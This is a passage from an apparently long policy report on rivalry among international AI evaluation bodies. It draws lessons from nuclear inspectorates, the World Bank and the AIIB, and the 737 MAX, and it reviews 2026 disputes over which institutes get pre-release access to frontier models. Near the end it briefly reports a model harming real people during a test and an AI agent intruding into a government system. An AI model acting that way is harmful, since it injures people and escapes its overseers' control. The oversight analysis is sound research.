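Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as competitive regime creation. That label fits WAICO's mission, since China offered it as an alternative to bodies that it considered too Western and too little concerned with development. The label fits evaluation less well, because Morse and Keohane's definition requires the challenger's rules or practices to conflict with the older institution's or significantly modify them, and WAICO has no rules or practices on testing. For now, the two bodies compete more for members and attention than over how to test models.

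### How competition could weaken oversight

The most familiar danger is that developers or states choose the most lenient body. This is a form of forum shopping, which means choosing the body most likely to give the result one wants. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied governments that could take a complaint to a regional body, to the WTO or to nobody. He argued that they consider the precedent as well as the ruling. A government that wins at the WTO can cite the ruling against every other member, but those members can also cite it against that government. Some complainants therefore prefer a forum where the precedent applies to fewer countries.

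A developer could reason in the same way. If it gives one institute an unreleased model without safeguards, nine others may ask for the same. It might therefore choose an evaluator whose requests nobody else will copy, even if that evaluator is no more lenient. Busch's third option also matters, because a developer can decline testing altogether wherever it is voluntary.

Forum shopping also distorts institutions' records by changing which cases each one receives. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that WTO rules filter the hardest trade disputes into the WTO, while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. If developers sent only their safest models to one institute, outsiders could learn little from its high pass rate about how strict it was.

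However, actors can also shop for stricter rules. In the 1990s, campaigners and governments frustrated with weak UN rules on landmines negotiated a separate ban. States signed it in 1997, and it took effect within two years. This strategy is limited because a strict forum binds only those who join, and the United States, China and Russia opposed the ban. Competition drives standards down when the tested party chooses the tester and any tester's approval is enough, but it can drive them up when the tester is chosen by buyers, insurers or regulators who want to know about dangers.

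Another risk is that standards diverge. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, which the Montreal Protocol encouraged as a replacement for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, so one agreement encouraged the use of gases that another was meant to reduce, and governments took nearly three decades to resolve the conflict. In AI, one body might reward a model for refusing all questions about dangerous chemistry while another marked it down for being useless to chemists. States sometimes create such conflicts deliberately, writing incompatible rules in one forum to force a change in another, which Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency".

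They also found that such conflicts get attention and may eventually be resolved. After the biodiversity convention gave states rights over their plants in 1992, the international gene banks, which had always been open to everyone, first tried without success to ignore the new rule or to separate older samples from newer ones. In 2002 governments agreed on a treaty that created a shared pool for 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. That was a good outcome, but it took ten years, which is a very long time in AI. Divergence does less harm when testers publish their methods and can quickly trace the cause of a difference, as the American and Singaporean institutes did with their mathematics scores.

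Competition can also divide scarce experts among institutions. Cihon and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that each new organisation would have to hire from the same small group of machine learning specialists. Developers' staff also have limited time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways or wait through several rounds of tests that yield the same evidence.

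Specialisation would reduce both problems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), private evaluators already specialise: Apollo Research focuses mainly on deception, Transluce on methods that look inside a model, and SecureBio on biological risks. National institutes could divide the work similarly, but only if they trust one another's results. If only one institute tests for biological risks, nobody checks its findings. A small pool of experts can either cover more risks or cover fewer and double-check the results, however many organisations they are spread across.

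The last danger is that nobody is responsible. Suppose a model with a dangerous skill reaches the public after the institute that tested it gave advice, the Network published a method, the UN Panel summarised the research, and a group of leaders called for better testing. All of them would have done their jobs without any of them being responsible for stopping the release. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a recent book by Maas, the law professor Chesterman (2026) worries about an arrangement in which nobody "is holding the plans".

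A single body would make it clearer who is responsible, but there would be no backup if it failed. Separate institutions would leave the same gap only if all of them failed at once, as Cihon and colleagues observe. Governments can also assign responsibility without merging institutions, by giving one authority in each market the final decision and letting the others advise it. That authority needs legal power over releases, as the European Commission has in the EU.

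### How competition could strengthen oversight

A second evaluator can catch what the first missed, especially if it writes its own questions and uses its own tools. The main objection is that evaluators are often less independent than they look. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes developers that limit evaluators' access to details of a model and set very short deadlines. Two institutes with the same restricted access for the same few days will probably miss the same things.

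Institutes can also depend on each other. Adan and colleagues coded 29 institute roles across the Network's three joint tests, recording separately who designed each test and who ran the models. This matters because an institute that only grades answers from another's test cannot discover that the test left something out. A second evaluation is most useful when the second team has its own access, methods and funding.

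New bodies could also serve countries that existing ones exclude. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the main AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. However, Cihon and colleagues argue that wide membership tends to produce weak commitments, a problem they call the dilemma of breadth and depth. Their example is the Paris climate agreement. Negotiators weakened it so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States then decided to leave anyway.

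Guey and colleagues offer some evidence of a similar trade-off in AI. They coded 15 institutions and agreements and found that those screening members for shared values emphasised rights and safety, while those open to all states gave more weight to sovereignty and development. But their index subtracts rights and safety from sovereignty, development and openness, so a body that strongly emphasised both safety and development would score near the middle, as would one that emphasised neither. They also scored WAICO before states agreed on its treaty, which includes safety among its purposes. Whether an open body can take safety seriously remains uncertain.

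Several bodies can try different methods, which is valuable when nobody yet knows how best to test an AI agent. The idea owes much to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share water and fisheries. She found that overlapping groups of users, officials and private organisations could manage these resources without a single authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies her argument to AI and suggests that such "polycentric" governance may suit the field better than a hierarchy.

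Chesterman finds this optimism hard to share when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. There is also a practical problem, because the fishers Ostrom studied could see whether the fish were disappearing, while a government with a poor test may not learn that the test is poor until someone misuses a model. Trying different test methods is useful only if somebody compares the methods on the same models and others adopt the ones that work.

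Finally, a rival institution can put pressure on one that resists reform. In Morse and Keohane's best example, UN sanctions froze the assets of suspected terrorists, who had no fair way to challenge their listing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation implementing the sanctions. The Security Council had resisted major reform for years, but in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and in 2011 it made her recommendations hard to overrule. By 2013, 26 names had come off the list through her office, and only three requests had failed.

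The court could make 27 countries stop applying the sanctions, so the Council could not ignore it. Few rivals have that leverage. The World Health Organization (WHO) resisted outside pressure over its vaccine work and in 1999 announced the end of an initiative that its critics had pushed for. A year later, the critics founded the vaccine alliance GAVI outside the WHO. GAVI worked well with industry, but the WHO lost authority. Vaccine work improved because GAVI did the job itself. A new AI body would need real testing ability to do the same. Morse and Keohane chose their cases to illustrate a concept and did not test how often such challenges succeed.

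### One central body

To avoid the problems of overlap, states could put evaluation under a single organisation, as the Call for Control's signatories suggested exploring. Cihon and colleagues weighed this idea against the history of other treaties. A central body has more political power. The WTO, for example, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body can also save money by ending duplication, which helps poor states and civil society groups that can't send people to every meeting.

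Central bodies are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A company or government that wants to influence a central body has only one organization to lobby. A group of small bodies also has a weakness, because only powerful actors have the resources to lobby all of them.

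Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but that a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better attempts. They advised watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. This advice was cautious but reasonable in 2020, when there was little to centralise.

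Later writers have questioned the choice itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view that governments are unlikely to create strong new institutions soon and should improve the ones they have. It cites Klein and Patrick, who imagine different states joining different initiatives and starting with non-binding promises. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that regime complex theory fits commercial AI reasonably well but not strategic AI, where rival blocs build military systems, restrict exports and share intelligence only with allies. Frontier evaluation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the same test of a model's hacking skill can inform both a software buyer and an intelligence agency.

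The most important objection for evaluation comes from Chesterman, who argues that the design of institutions cannot be separated from power, and that a few companies decide what to build, with what safeguards and when to release it. He accepts that states also have power, for example over exports of advanced chips. A new central evaluator would have the same trouble getting access to unreleased models as the national institutes do now. Centralisation might strengthen its negotiating position, but only if the states where developers are based wanted it to.

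### A worked example with two evaluators

The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluator A detects a certain dangerous capability in 70% of the models that have it, and evaluator B detects it in 40%. Each raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models. A model can go on sale only with the approval the rules require.

Suppose evaluator A misses 30% of dangerous models, evaluator B misses 60%, and their errors are independent. If release needs both approvals, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss the danger, which happens 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time. If the developer may choose B alone, the figure is 60%. If the developer can go to both and use either approval, a dangerous model is stopped only when both detect the danger, which happens 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time, so 72% get through.

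Requiring both bodies to approve a model also blocks more safe models. If each body wrongly rejects 10% of safe models and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

| Release rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve, independent errors | 18% | 19% |
| A must approve | 30% | 10% |
| Developer chooses B alone | 60% | 10% |
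| Both must approve, but both run B's test and get identical results | 60% | 10% |
| Either approval is enough, independent errors | 72% | 1% |

In the fourth row, both bodies use the same flawed test. The developer still needs two approvals, but the second adds no information, and the public is no safer than if the developer had chosen B alone.

Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose the evaluators share a set of questions that fails to reveal the danger in 20% of dangerous models, whoever asks them. To keep their overall detection rates at 70% and 40%, A must catch 87.5% of the remaining dangerous models and B 50%. If their other errors are independent, both evaluators miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 25% of dangerous models, up from 18% without the shared questions, even though each evaluator's own detection rate is unchanged.

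Two evaluators can also catch more dangerous models together than they would if their errors were independent. If B concentrated on the kinds of model that A tends to miss, the 40% of dangerous models that B catches could include all of the 30% that A misses, and none would go undetected. Real evaluators will not complement each other so completely, but this is a reason to fund a second institute that works differently from the first.

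Adding a third evaluator, C, that is as good as B and makes independent errors has opposite effects under different release rules. If all three must approve a model, the share of dangerous models released falls from 18% to about 11%. If any one approval is enough, the share rises from 72% to about 89%. The release rule and the independence of the tests therefore matter at least as much as the number of bodies.

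The example also gives a rough answer to the worry about scarce experts. Suppose B can exist only if it hires some of A's staff, which makes A less effective. If both must approve, the pair still beats the original A as long as A's detection rate stays above 50%. At exactly 50%, the pair's miss rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, the same as the original A's. If the developer may choose between A and B, any loss of staff from A makes oversight worse.

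False alarms could weaken political support for the strict rule. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, requiring both approvals stops about 8 dangerous models and 17 safe ones. Developers would complain, with some justification, that two out of three blocked models were safe. One remedy is to respond to a single alarm with a further test instead of a final refusal, as long as the further test is not simply another chance to pass.

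### What the example leaves out

The example's largest simplification is to assume that an alarm stops a release, when most national institutes can only advise. It also assumes that every developer submits its model. Where testing is voluntary, a developer can skip evaluation, and the detection rates are then irrelevant.

Those rates would also change with access, time and computing power, and a developer that knows B's questions can prepare a model to pass them. A strict rule might also lead developers to fix a danger before anyone tests for it, and a count of detections would not include that benefit.

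The evaluators in the example never talk to each other. In practice, A could warn B about a suspicious result, which would help B find the danger, but if A were wrong, B might repeat the mistake. The evaluators in the example also agree on what counts as dangerous, whereas two governments might disagree about whether the same score is dangerous. Every test also takes time and carries some risk of its own, as the British incident of July 2026 showed.

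## Evidence from rival institutions in other fields

Nuclear inspectors, development banks and aviation authorities have worked for years alongside other bodies that do much the same job. Their records contain real figures for some of the assumptions in the two-evaluator calculation, such as what a second check costs and how independent it is of the first.

### Two nuclear inspectorates in the same plants

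Nuclear safeguards are checks that nobody is diverting material from civilian plants to weapons. In the European Union, two bodies carry them out. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects on behalf of the EU, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of its members worldwide. Other governments wanted the IAEA to inspect as well because they did not want to rely on Europeans inspecting themselves.

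Neither body depends on a plant owner's voluntary cooperation. The agreement between them, which the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv reproduces, refers to operating records, inspections by Community officials and a system of sanctions.

The two bodies negotiated that agreement in the early 1970s and promised to avoid unnecessary duplication, but they still duplicated a great deal of work. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work, and at others the two formed joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, then both managers at the IAEA, quantified some of the duplication in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995). The IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material for analysis in 1990, and they assume that Euratom took at least as many. That would make over 600 samples, when about half would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance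 systems.

In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", whose main principle was "one job, one person". At an ordinary reactor, inspectors check the full inventory once a year and make three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, which a single inspector from either body can carry out. Euratom can install and remove the surveillance cameras, while the IAEA uses seals and location devices to confirm that the cameras are in the right place and nobody has tampered with them. Staff from both bodies review the recordings together in Luxembourg, and each body then reaches its own conclusion. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, insisted on separate conclusions, telling his board that members would not accept anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks".

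The savings were large. The table shows IAEA effort in person-days (one inspector working for one day). Mixed-oxide fuel needs closer monitoring than ordinary uranium fuel because it contains plutonium.

| Where the IAEA inspected | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290 |
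| All plants under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The overall fall of 60% overstates what the reform achieved, because two large facilities also shut down and the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. The 86% fall at the German plant is probably a better measure of how much effort the old system wasted, though Thorstensen and Chitumbo call the fuel plants extreme cases. The IAEA moved some of the inspectors' time to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, so the main harm from the duplication had been weaker coverage elsewhere.

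Thorstensen and Chitumbo give no example of one inspectorate finding something that the other had missed. Such cases may be confidential, and a second inspectorate may also deter cheating, which would not appear in inspection findings. Both men were also describing their own employer's reform. Their article is good evidence that double inspection was expensive, but it can't show how much safety Europe would have lost with one inspectorate.

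Argentina and Brazil have a similar arrangement. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries. The closest equivalent in AI would be American and Chinese institutes testing each other's models. However, Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry when they created the agency, which helped them to prove it.

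AI institutes could copy the division of labour fairly directly. One institute would run an expensive test, a second would receive the complete logs, and each would write its own verdict. Instead of seals on cameras, they could use a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer later released. This arrangement would have suited the Network's joint tests, where only a few institutes ran the models.

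The later history of safeguards is a less useful guide for AI evaluation. Once the IAEA is confident that a state's nuclear activities are peaceful, it applies less prescriptive checks that take less effort. That works because a reactor with a clean record is still the same reactor a year later. A developer's next model may have abilities that the last one lacked, so an evaluator can learn something about the company from a clean record but much less about the new model.

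### The World Bank after China founded a rival

Development banks are a better test than European nuclear inspection of what happens when the party under scrutiny can choose who scrutinizes it, because a government that wants to build a road can choose its lender, while a nuclear plant has no choice of inspector.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in January 2016 under Chinese leadership, with 57 founding members but without the United States or Japan. Many borrowers were tired of the World Bank's slow approvals and of its conditions, the policy changes a government must make to get a loan. Researchers have since studied whether Chinese competition eased the World Bank's conditions, reduced its business or made evaluations more favorable.

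The evidence on loan conditions is mixed. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, compared the average number of conditions on World Bank loans to 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 with the aid each country had received the year before from China and other donors. After allowing for differences in debt, income and politics, countries with more Chinese aid had fewer conditions on their World Bank loans.

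The size of the effect is uncertain because the two versions of the study describe it differently. The published abstract gives 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. The working paper, Hernandez (2015), gives 16% fewer for each "log point", or multiplication of aid by about 2.7. The working paper's version is far more believable, because if every extra 1% of aid removed 15% of the conditions, ten such increases would remove about 80% of them. The result for China also disappeared in one version of the analysis that used fewer control variables, and the figures for Chinese aid came from media reports.

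Maroof, in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, also concluded that China was changing how the World Bank gives aid in Africa. But Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found no significant effect in nearly 600 loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018. Their estimate is consistent with anything from about 5% fewer conditions to 1% more when Chinese aid rises by one standard deviation. China may have mattered more in Africa than elsewhere. The World Bank also had firm internal norms by then about how many conditions a loan should carry, which left less room for competition to affect that number.

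Clark and Dolan did find that countries voting least like the United States at the UN received about 30% more loan conditions than those voting most like it. The officials they interviewed recalled no requests to weaken a loan's terms. The researchers think staff either anticipated what their largest shareholder wanted or shared its outlook. An AI institute could favour its own government in the same way without any minister asking, and a rival institute would not prevent that.

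The evidence of lost business is clearer. In *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) cite their earlier finding that the AIIB's founders took on over 20% fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects in its first three years. That earlier research covered 155 countries from 1992 to 2019 and used a statistical model to estimate how many projects the founders would have had without the AIIB. Each developing-country founder had about 0.66 fewer a year than estimated. The founders did not cut back on other kinds of project, such as schools and health, which the AIIB did not yet finance. The gap had narrowed by 2019, so it may have been temporary.

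Qian and colleagues then asked whether the World Bank tried to win the founders back by grading their projects more generously. This question is the closest parallel to competition between AI evaluators. World Bank staff rate each finished project on a six-point scale. An internal but independent group reviews every rating from the documents and re-examines some projects through site visits and interviews. The researchers compared ratings before and after 2016, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

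| Outcome for AIIB founders from 2016 | Projects in the analysis | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rating, all projects | 3,192 | 0.11 points higher |
| Staff rating, projects with cheap loans or grants for poorer countries | 1,965 | 0.19 points higher |
| Staff rating, other projects | 1,226 | No clear change |
| Chance of a downgrade after a review of documents | 2,673 | No clear change |
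| Chance of a downgrade after a field review | 348 | 37 percentage points lower |

An average rise of 0.11 points is equivalent to staff raising one project in nine by a single grade. It is significant only at the 10% level. The result for poorer countries is stronger, which makes sense because past ratings help decide how much cheap finance those countries get. Countries that joined the AIIB later, when their support mattered less, received no such rise.

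The founders' projects may also have improved. Qian and colleagues treat the lower chance of a downgrade in the field as a sign that even the independent reviewers went easy on the founders. But reviewers would also downgrade fewer projects if the projects were better or if the staff had rated them accurately. Only 348 projects had field reviews, and the reviewers did not choose them at random. Of three World Bank economists interviewed for the study, two found favourable treatment plausible and one had never seen it. On balance, the study doesn't prove quiet leniency but makes it likely enough to worry about.

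*In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) found that the US representative at the World Bank, by contrast, became more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects for founders that had been close to the United States, but the projects still went ahead.

### Cooperation between the two banks

The AIIB cooperated with the World Bank as well as competing with it. Three months after opening, it signed an agreement to finance projects jointly with the World Bank, which would prepare and supervise them under its own rules on procurement and on environmental and social protection. The AIIB (2016) said nearly a dozen joint projects were under discussion. A year later, the banks agreed to exchange staff and share analysis, according to the AIIB (2017).

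The new bank's design also became more like those of older development banks. Yun Sun, writing for the Stimson Center (2015), attributes this change to the European countries that joined early and negotiated from inside. China had planned to supply half of the capital but settled for about 30%, with 26.06% of the votes. Officials also stopped mentioning the export of surplus Chinese goods as an aim. The Center for Global Development's *I Just Read the AIIB's Articles of Agreement* (2015) noted that the founding text clearly drew on those of existing development banks, though it gave China a veto over more decisions than their largest shareholders usually have.

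*The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the AIIB had 110 members by March 2026 and had financed over 300 projects with roughly $70 billion. Other development banks jointly finance and lead more than a third of its portfolio. With about 700 staff to the World Bank's 20,000, the AIIB depends on these other banks for some of its checking. It has also guaranteed $1 billion of the World Bank's loans. People affected by AIIB projects can appeal to an accountability office, but Zhu reports that the office has not yet registered a complaint, which campaigners take as a sign that it does not work.

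WAICO could follow a similar path if countries with testing experience joined early and brought the Network's methods. So far that looks unlikely. Britain, France, Germany and Australia all helped to found the AIIB, but none of them has signed the WAICO agreement. The World Bank could also offer the AIIB staff to prepare and supervise projects. National AI institutes could offer WAICO their test methods, but they could not share unreleased models without the developers' consent.

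Older banks have also begun to rely on each other. In February 2025 the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank agreed that one of them would lead each joint project. Antara (2026), the Indonesian news agency, reported that the two banks' different rules and paperwork had often overwhelmed countries with little administrative capacity. The World Bank now leads a health project in Fiji, and the Asian Development Bank leads a transport project in Tonga. A small AI developer dealing with ten institutes, each with its own access procedure, would welcome a similar arrangement.

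An AI evaluator also risks being lenient if it needs developers to come back. Britain's AI Security Institute earns nothing from developers, so it has less reason than a lender to flatter them, but it needs their consent to see their next models. A private evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a stronger reason to be lenient. If either softened a verdict, it would probably do so by a fraction of a grade, as the World Bank may have done, and nobody could spot that in a single report. Researchers could look for this pattern at the World Bank only because it publishes thousands of ratings on one scale. They could not repeat the study on frontier models, because there are too few public results and the institutes do not grade on a common scale.

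### Aircraft certificates and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have gone much further than AI institutes in accepting each other's work. An airliner needs approval in each market where airlines will register it, but repeating every test would be slow and expensive. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) share the job. The authority on the manufacturer's side of the Atlantic certifies the design in full. The other validates that certificate, focusing on new or unusual features and points where the two sets of rules differ.

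The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make some checks on its behalf. When EASA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it therefore relied partly on the FAA, which relied partly on Boeing.

The weak point was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA officials who needed to know about this change did not, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Two crashes followed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

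An international panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the 737 MAX's certification later in 2019. It found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete and integrated function. A European authority that started from the same documents was likely to miss the same danger, so on this point its approval gave the public little protection beyond the FAA's.

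Having separate authorities proved more valuable after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU a day later. The FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding, but it followed on 13 March. Each authority had legal power over its own airspace, so China and the EU did not have to persuade the FAA first.

The Europeans then carried out their own review and test flights instead of accepting the FAA's conclusion about the repaired aircraft. They cleared it in January 2021, about two months after the Americans. Unlike the FAA, they let pilots switch off a distracting false alarm, and they got Boeing to agree to develop a third source of data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees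 who carry out checks on its behalf.

Neither side abandoned mutual recognition, and the 737 MAX alone would have been a poor reason to do so. Authorities have relied on each other's certificates for decades, and flying on large airliners is extremely safe. The 737 MAX shows how the system can fail, but nobody publishes a count of the faults that validation has caught, so we can't tell how often it fails.

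Boeing changed MCAS after regulators had assessed it, and the earlier assessment stayed in use. A similar problem can arise with AI models, which a developer can change in an afternoon by adding tools, raising the computing limit or training the model further. Institutes that accept each other's results would need to know exactly which version the first institute tested, and to agree on which changes make a result invalid.

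They would also need some access of their own. If Britain had responded to the White House's September 2026 request by accepting American results instead of running its own tests, it would have been in much the same position as EASA in 2017, but without EASA's power to ground aircraft.

### How far the comparisons hold

All three fields differ from frontier AI in ways that affect what evaluators can learn.

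| | Nuclear safeguards | Development banks | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to inspect | Comes with the loan | Condition of approval | Mostly voluntary outside the EU |
| What evaluators judge | Material they can weigh and count | Finished projects | A documented design | Abilities that vary with prompts and tools |
| Pace of change | Plants run for decades | Projects take years | Designs last for decades | Months |
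| Choice of evaluator | None | Borrower can choose another lender | None within a market | Developer can often choose or decline |

Nuclear inspectors and AI evaluators judge different things, and this difference is probably the hardest to overcome. The partnership between Euratom and the IAEA covered 129 facilities and 128 smaller locations, and inspectors could detect a missing fuel assembly by comparing the material at each site with its records. AI evaluators have no such record of a model's abilities, and weak elicitation can hide a dangerous skill.

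Pace matters nearly as much. The two inspectorates took about twenty years from their first agreement to reach a sensible division of labour. Within a few months in 2026, several models beat the UK institute's hardest simulated attack, which no model had beaten before. A treaty that fixed today's tests in detail would be out of date before most countries had ratified it.

Private ownership is a further problem because a developer can use a frontier model internally without a certificate. Airliners also come from private companies, but they can't legally carry passengers without one.

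The comparisons are still useful despite these differences, because the causes of failure were not specific to those fields. At the World Bank, the party being evaluated could turn to another institution. In the 737 MAX case, the second authority relied on information that had already misled the first. AI evaluation has both problems and fewer of the older fields' protections. Aviation had mature standards, compulsory testing and decades of accident reports, yet two authorities missed the same fault. The World Bank's ratings may have drifted even though it had published criteria and an independent review group. AI institutes rely on voluntary access and are still developing their methods, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

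The remedies from nuclear inspection are harder to apply to AI evaluation than the warnings. "One job, one person" worked because both inspectorates had a right of entry, knew what to measure and had watched each other work for years. AI institutes do not yet have that basis for specialising. They would do better to start by deliberately duplicating some tests, with each team setting its own questions and having its own access, and to record what the second team finds that the first did not. Thorstensen and Chitumbo had no figure for what the second inspection added at nuclear plants after two decades of double inspection.

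## Observed effects on frontier AI oversight since 2024

The bodies that deal with frontier AI have not coexisted for long, since WAICO and both declarations are less than six months old. Their short record includes a dispute over who may test new models, an AI agent's intrusion into a government system, and a new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. Most of these developments have a simpler cause than the growing number of bodies.

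### Western and Chinese standards

The Network's guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmark tests. The draft's closest Chinese counterpart is the Basic Security Requirements for generative AI services. China's cybersecurity standards committee published these requirements in February 2024, and they became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, a year later. The American draft covers how to get a reliable score, while the Chinese requirements list what companies must show before they offer a service to the public.

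Both approaches call for human review of a sample. The Network's members advise evaluators to compare an automated grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The 2024 Chinese text requires people to review the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. A developer could use the same human reviews for both purposes.

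A refusal that helps a model pass in China can count against it in an American report. Under the Chinese text, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Many of the forbidden questions are political, such as those about challenges to state power or national unity. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese. The Network's guide does not conflict with the Chinese text on refusals, because it has no pass mark and does not cover political content.

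A developer can avoid the conflict by making a model behave differently in each language or market. Kimi K2 Thinking was much less censored in English, though not necessarily for this reason. Such differences make results harder to compare, because two authorities may be testing different behaviour under the same model name.

China's compulsory assessment began in 2023, before the Network or WAICO existed, so rivalry between international bodies cannot have caused this conflict. Chinese censorship law is enough to explain it. Cooperation is an equally poor explanation for the match on human checks, since any careful tester who uses a machine to grade text would want people to check some of the grades. WAICO could later spread the Chinese rules to other members or help reconcile them with the Network's methods, but it has not yet adopted any standard.

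### Which institute gets the model

Forum shopping would be easier to see in developers' choice of evaluator. Four times in 2026, an institute or agency outside the United States lost access to a model, waited months for access or risked being left out.

| Date | Models | What happened | Explanation other than forum shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Foreign users temporarily lost access | American export restrictions |
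| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | American testers had access before release, but AISI did not | American policy, or AISI's pause in cyber testing |
| 10 September | Claude Mythos 5 | The EU's cybersecurity agency had access after months of talks | Caution about the model's hacking ability |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Developers launched the models while AISI's access was in doubt | A White House request |

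The release of Mythos 5.1 looks most like forum shopping. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but gave similar American organisations access. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners can use it. Four weeks earlier, AISI had published its account of Mythos 5 taking action against real people during a test, which gave Anthropic a possible motive for choosing an evaluator that publishes less.

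Two other explanations fit at least as well. AISI was still pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to send a model with relaxed safeguards to a laboratory that was still improving its containment. Neither side appears to have given this reason, however. The American government may also have been involved. Kelly reported that in late September a senior official defended the request to hold models back from AISI as "our policy with every new frontier model". If that was accurate, the policy already applied on 1 September.

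The evidence is clearer about the September request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI regained access after the White House dropped the request. Two competing companies are unlikely to have lost confidence in the same evaluator in the same week and regained it together, so the American government, rather than the developers, was probably deciding who could test. Most theory about forum shopping assumes that the party under scrutiny makes that choice.

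The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra, and describes five months of negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the wait at three months. Both figures can be right if the talks began in April, when Anthropic had released only the earlier Mythos Preview.

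AISI, which has no legal powers over developers, was running Mythos 5 in July, at least six weeks before ENISA's access became public. Established working relationships may therefore matter more than law in getting early access. However, this comparison is not a fair test of the AI Act, because the Commission could enforce its powers over these models only from 2 August, and ENISA does not have those powers. ENISA's access followed within six weeks of that date, but the negotiations had started long before.

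No developer appears to have publicly postponed a release because an institute had not finished testing. On 22 September the developers went ahead with release even though AISI's access was in doubt. The American government's 30-day early access could delay a launch, but the companies have not published enough to show whether it has.

### A planned private standards body

AI developers may soon set up their own evaluator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI said it was developing such a body with two competitors, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

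Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises a report by The Information on the three companies' plan for a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A working group has considered several well-known people as chief executive. There is no public account of the Authority's enforcement powers, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

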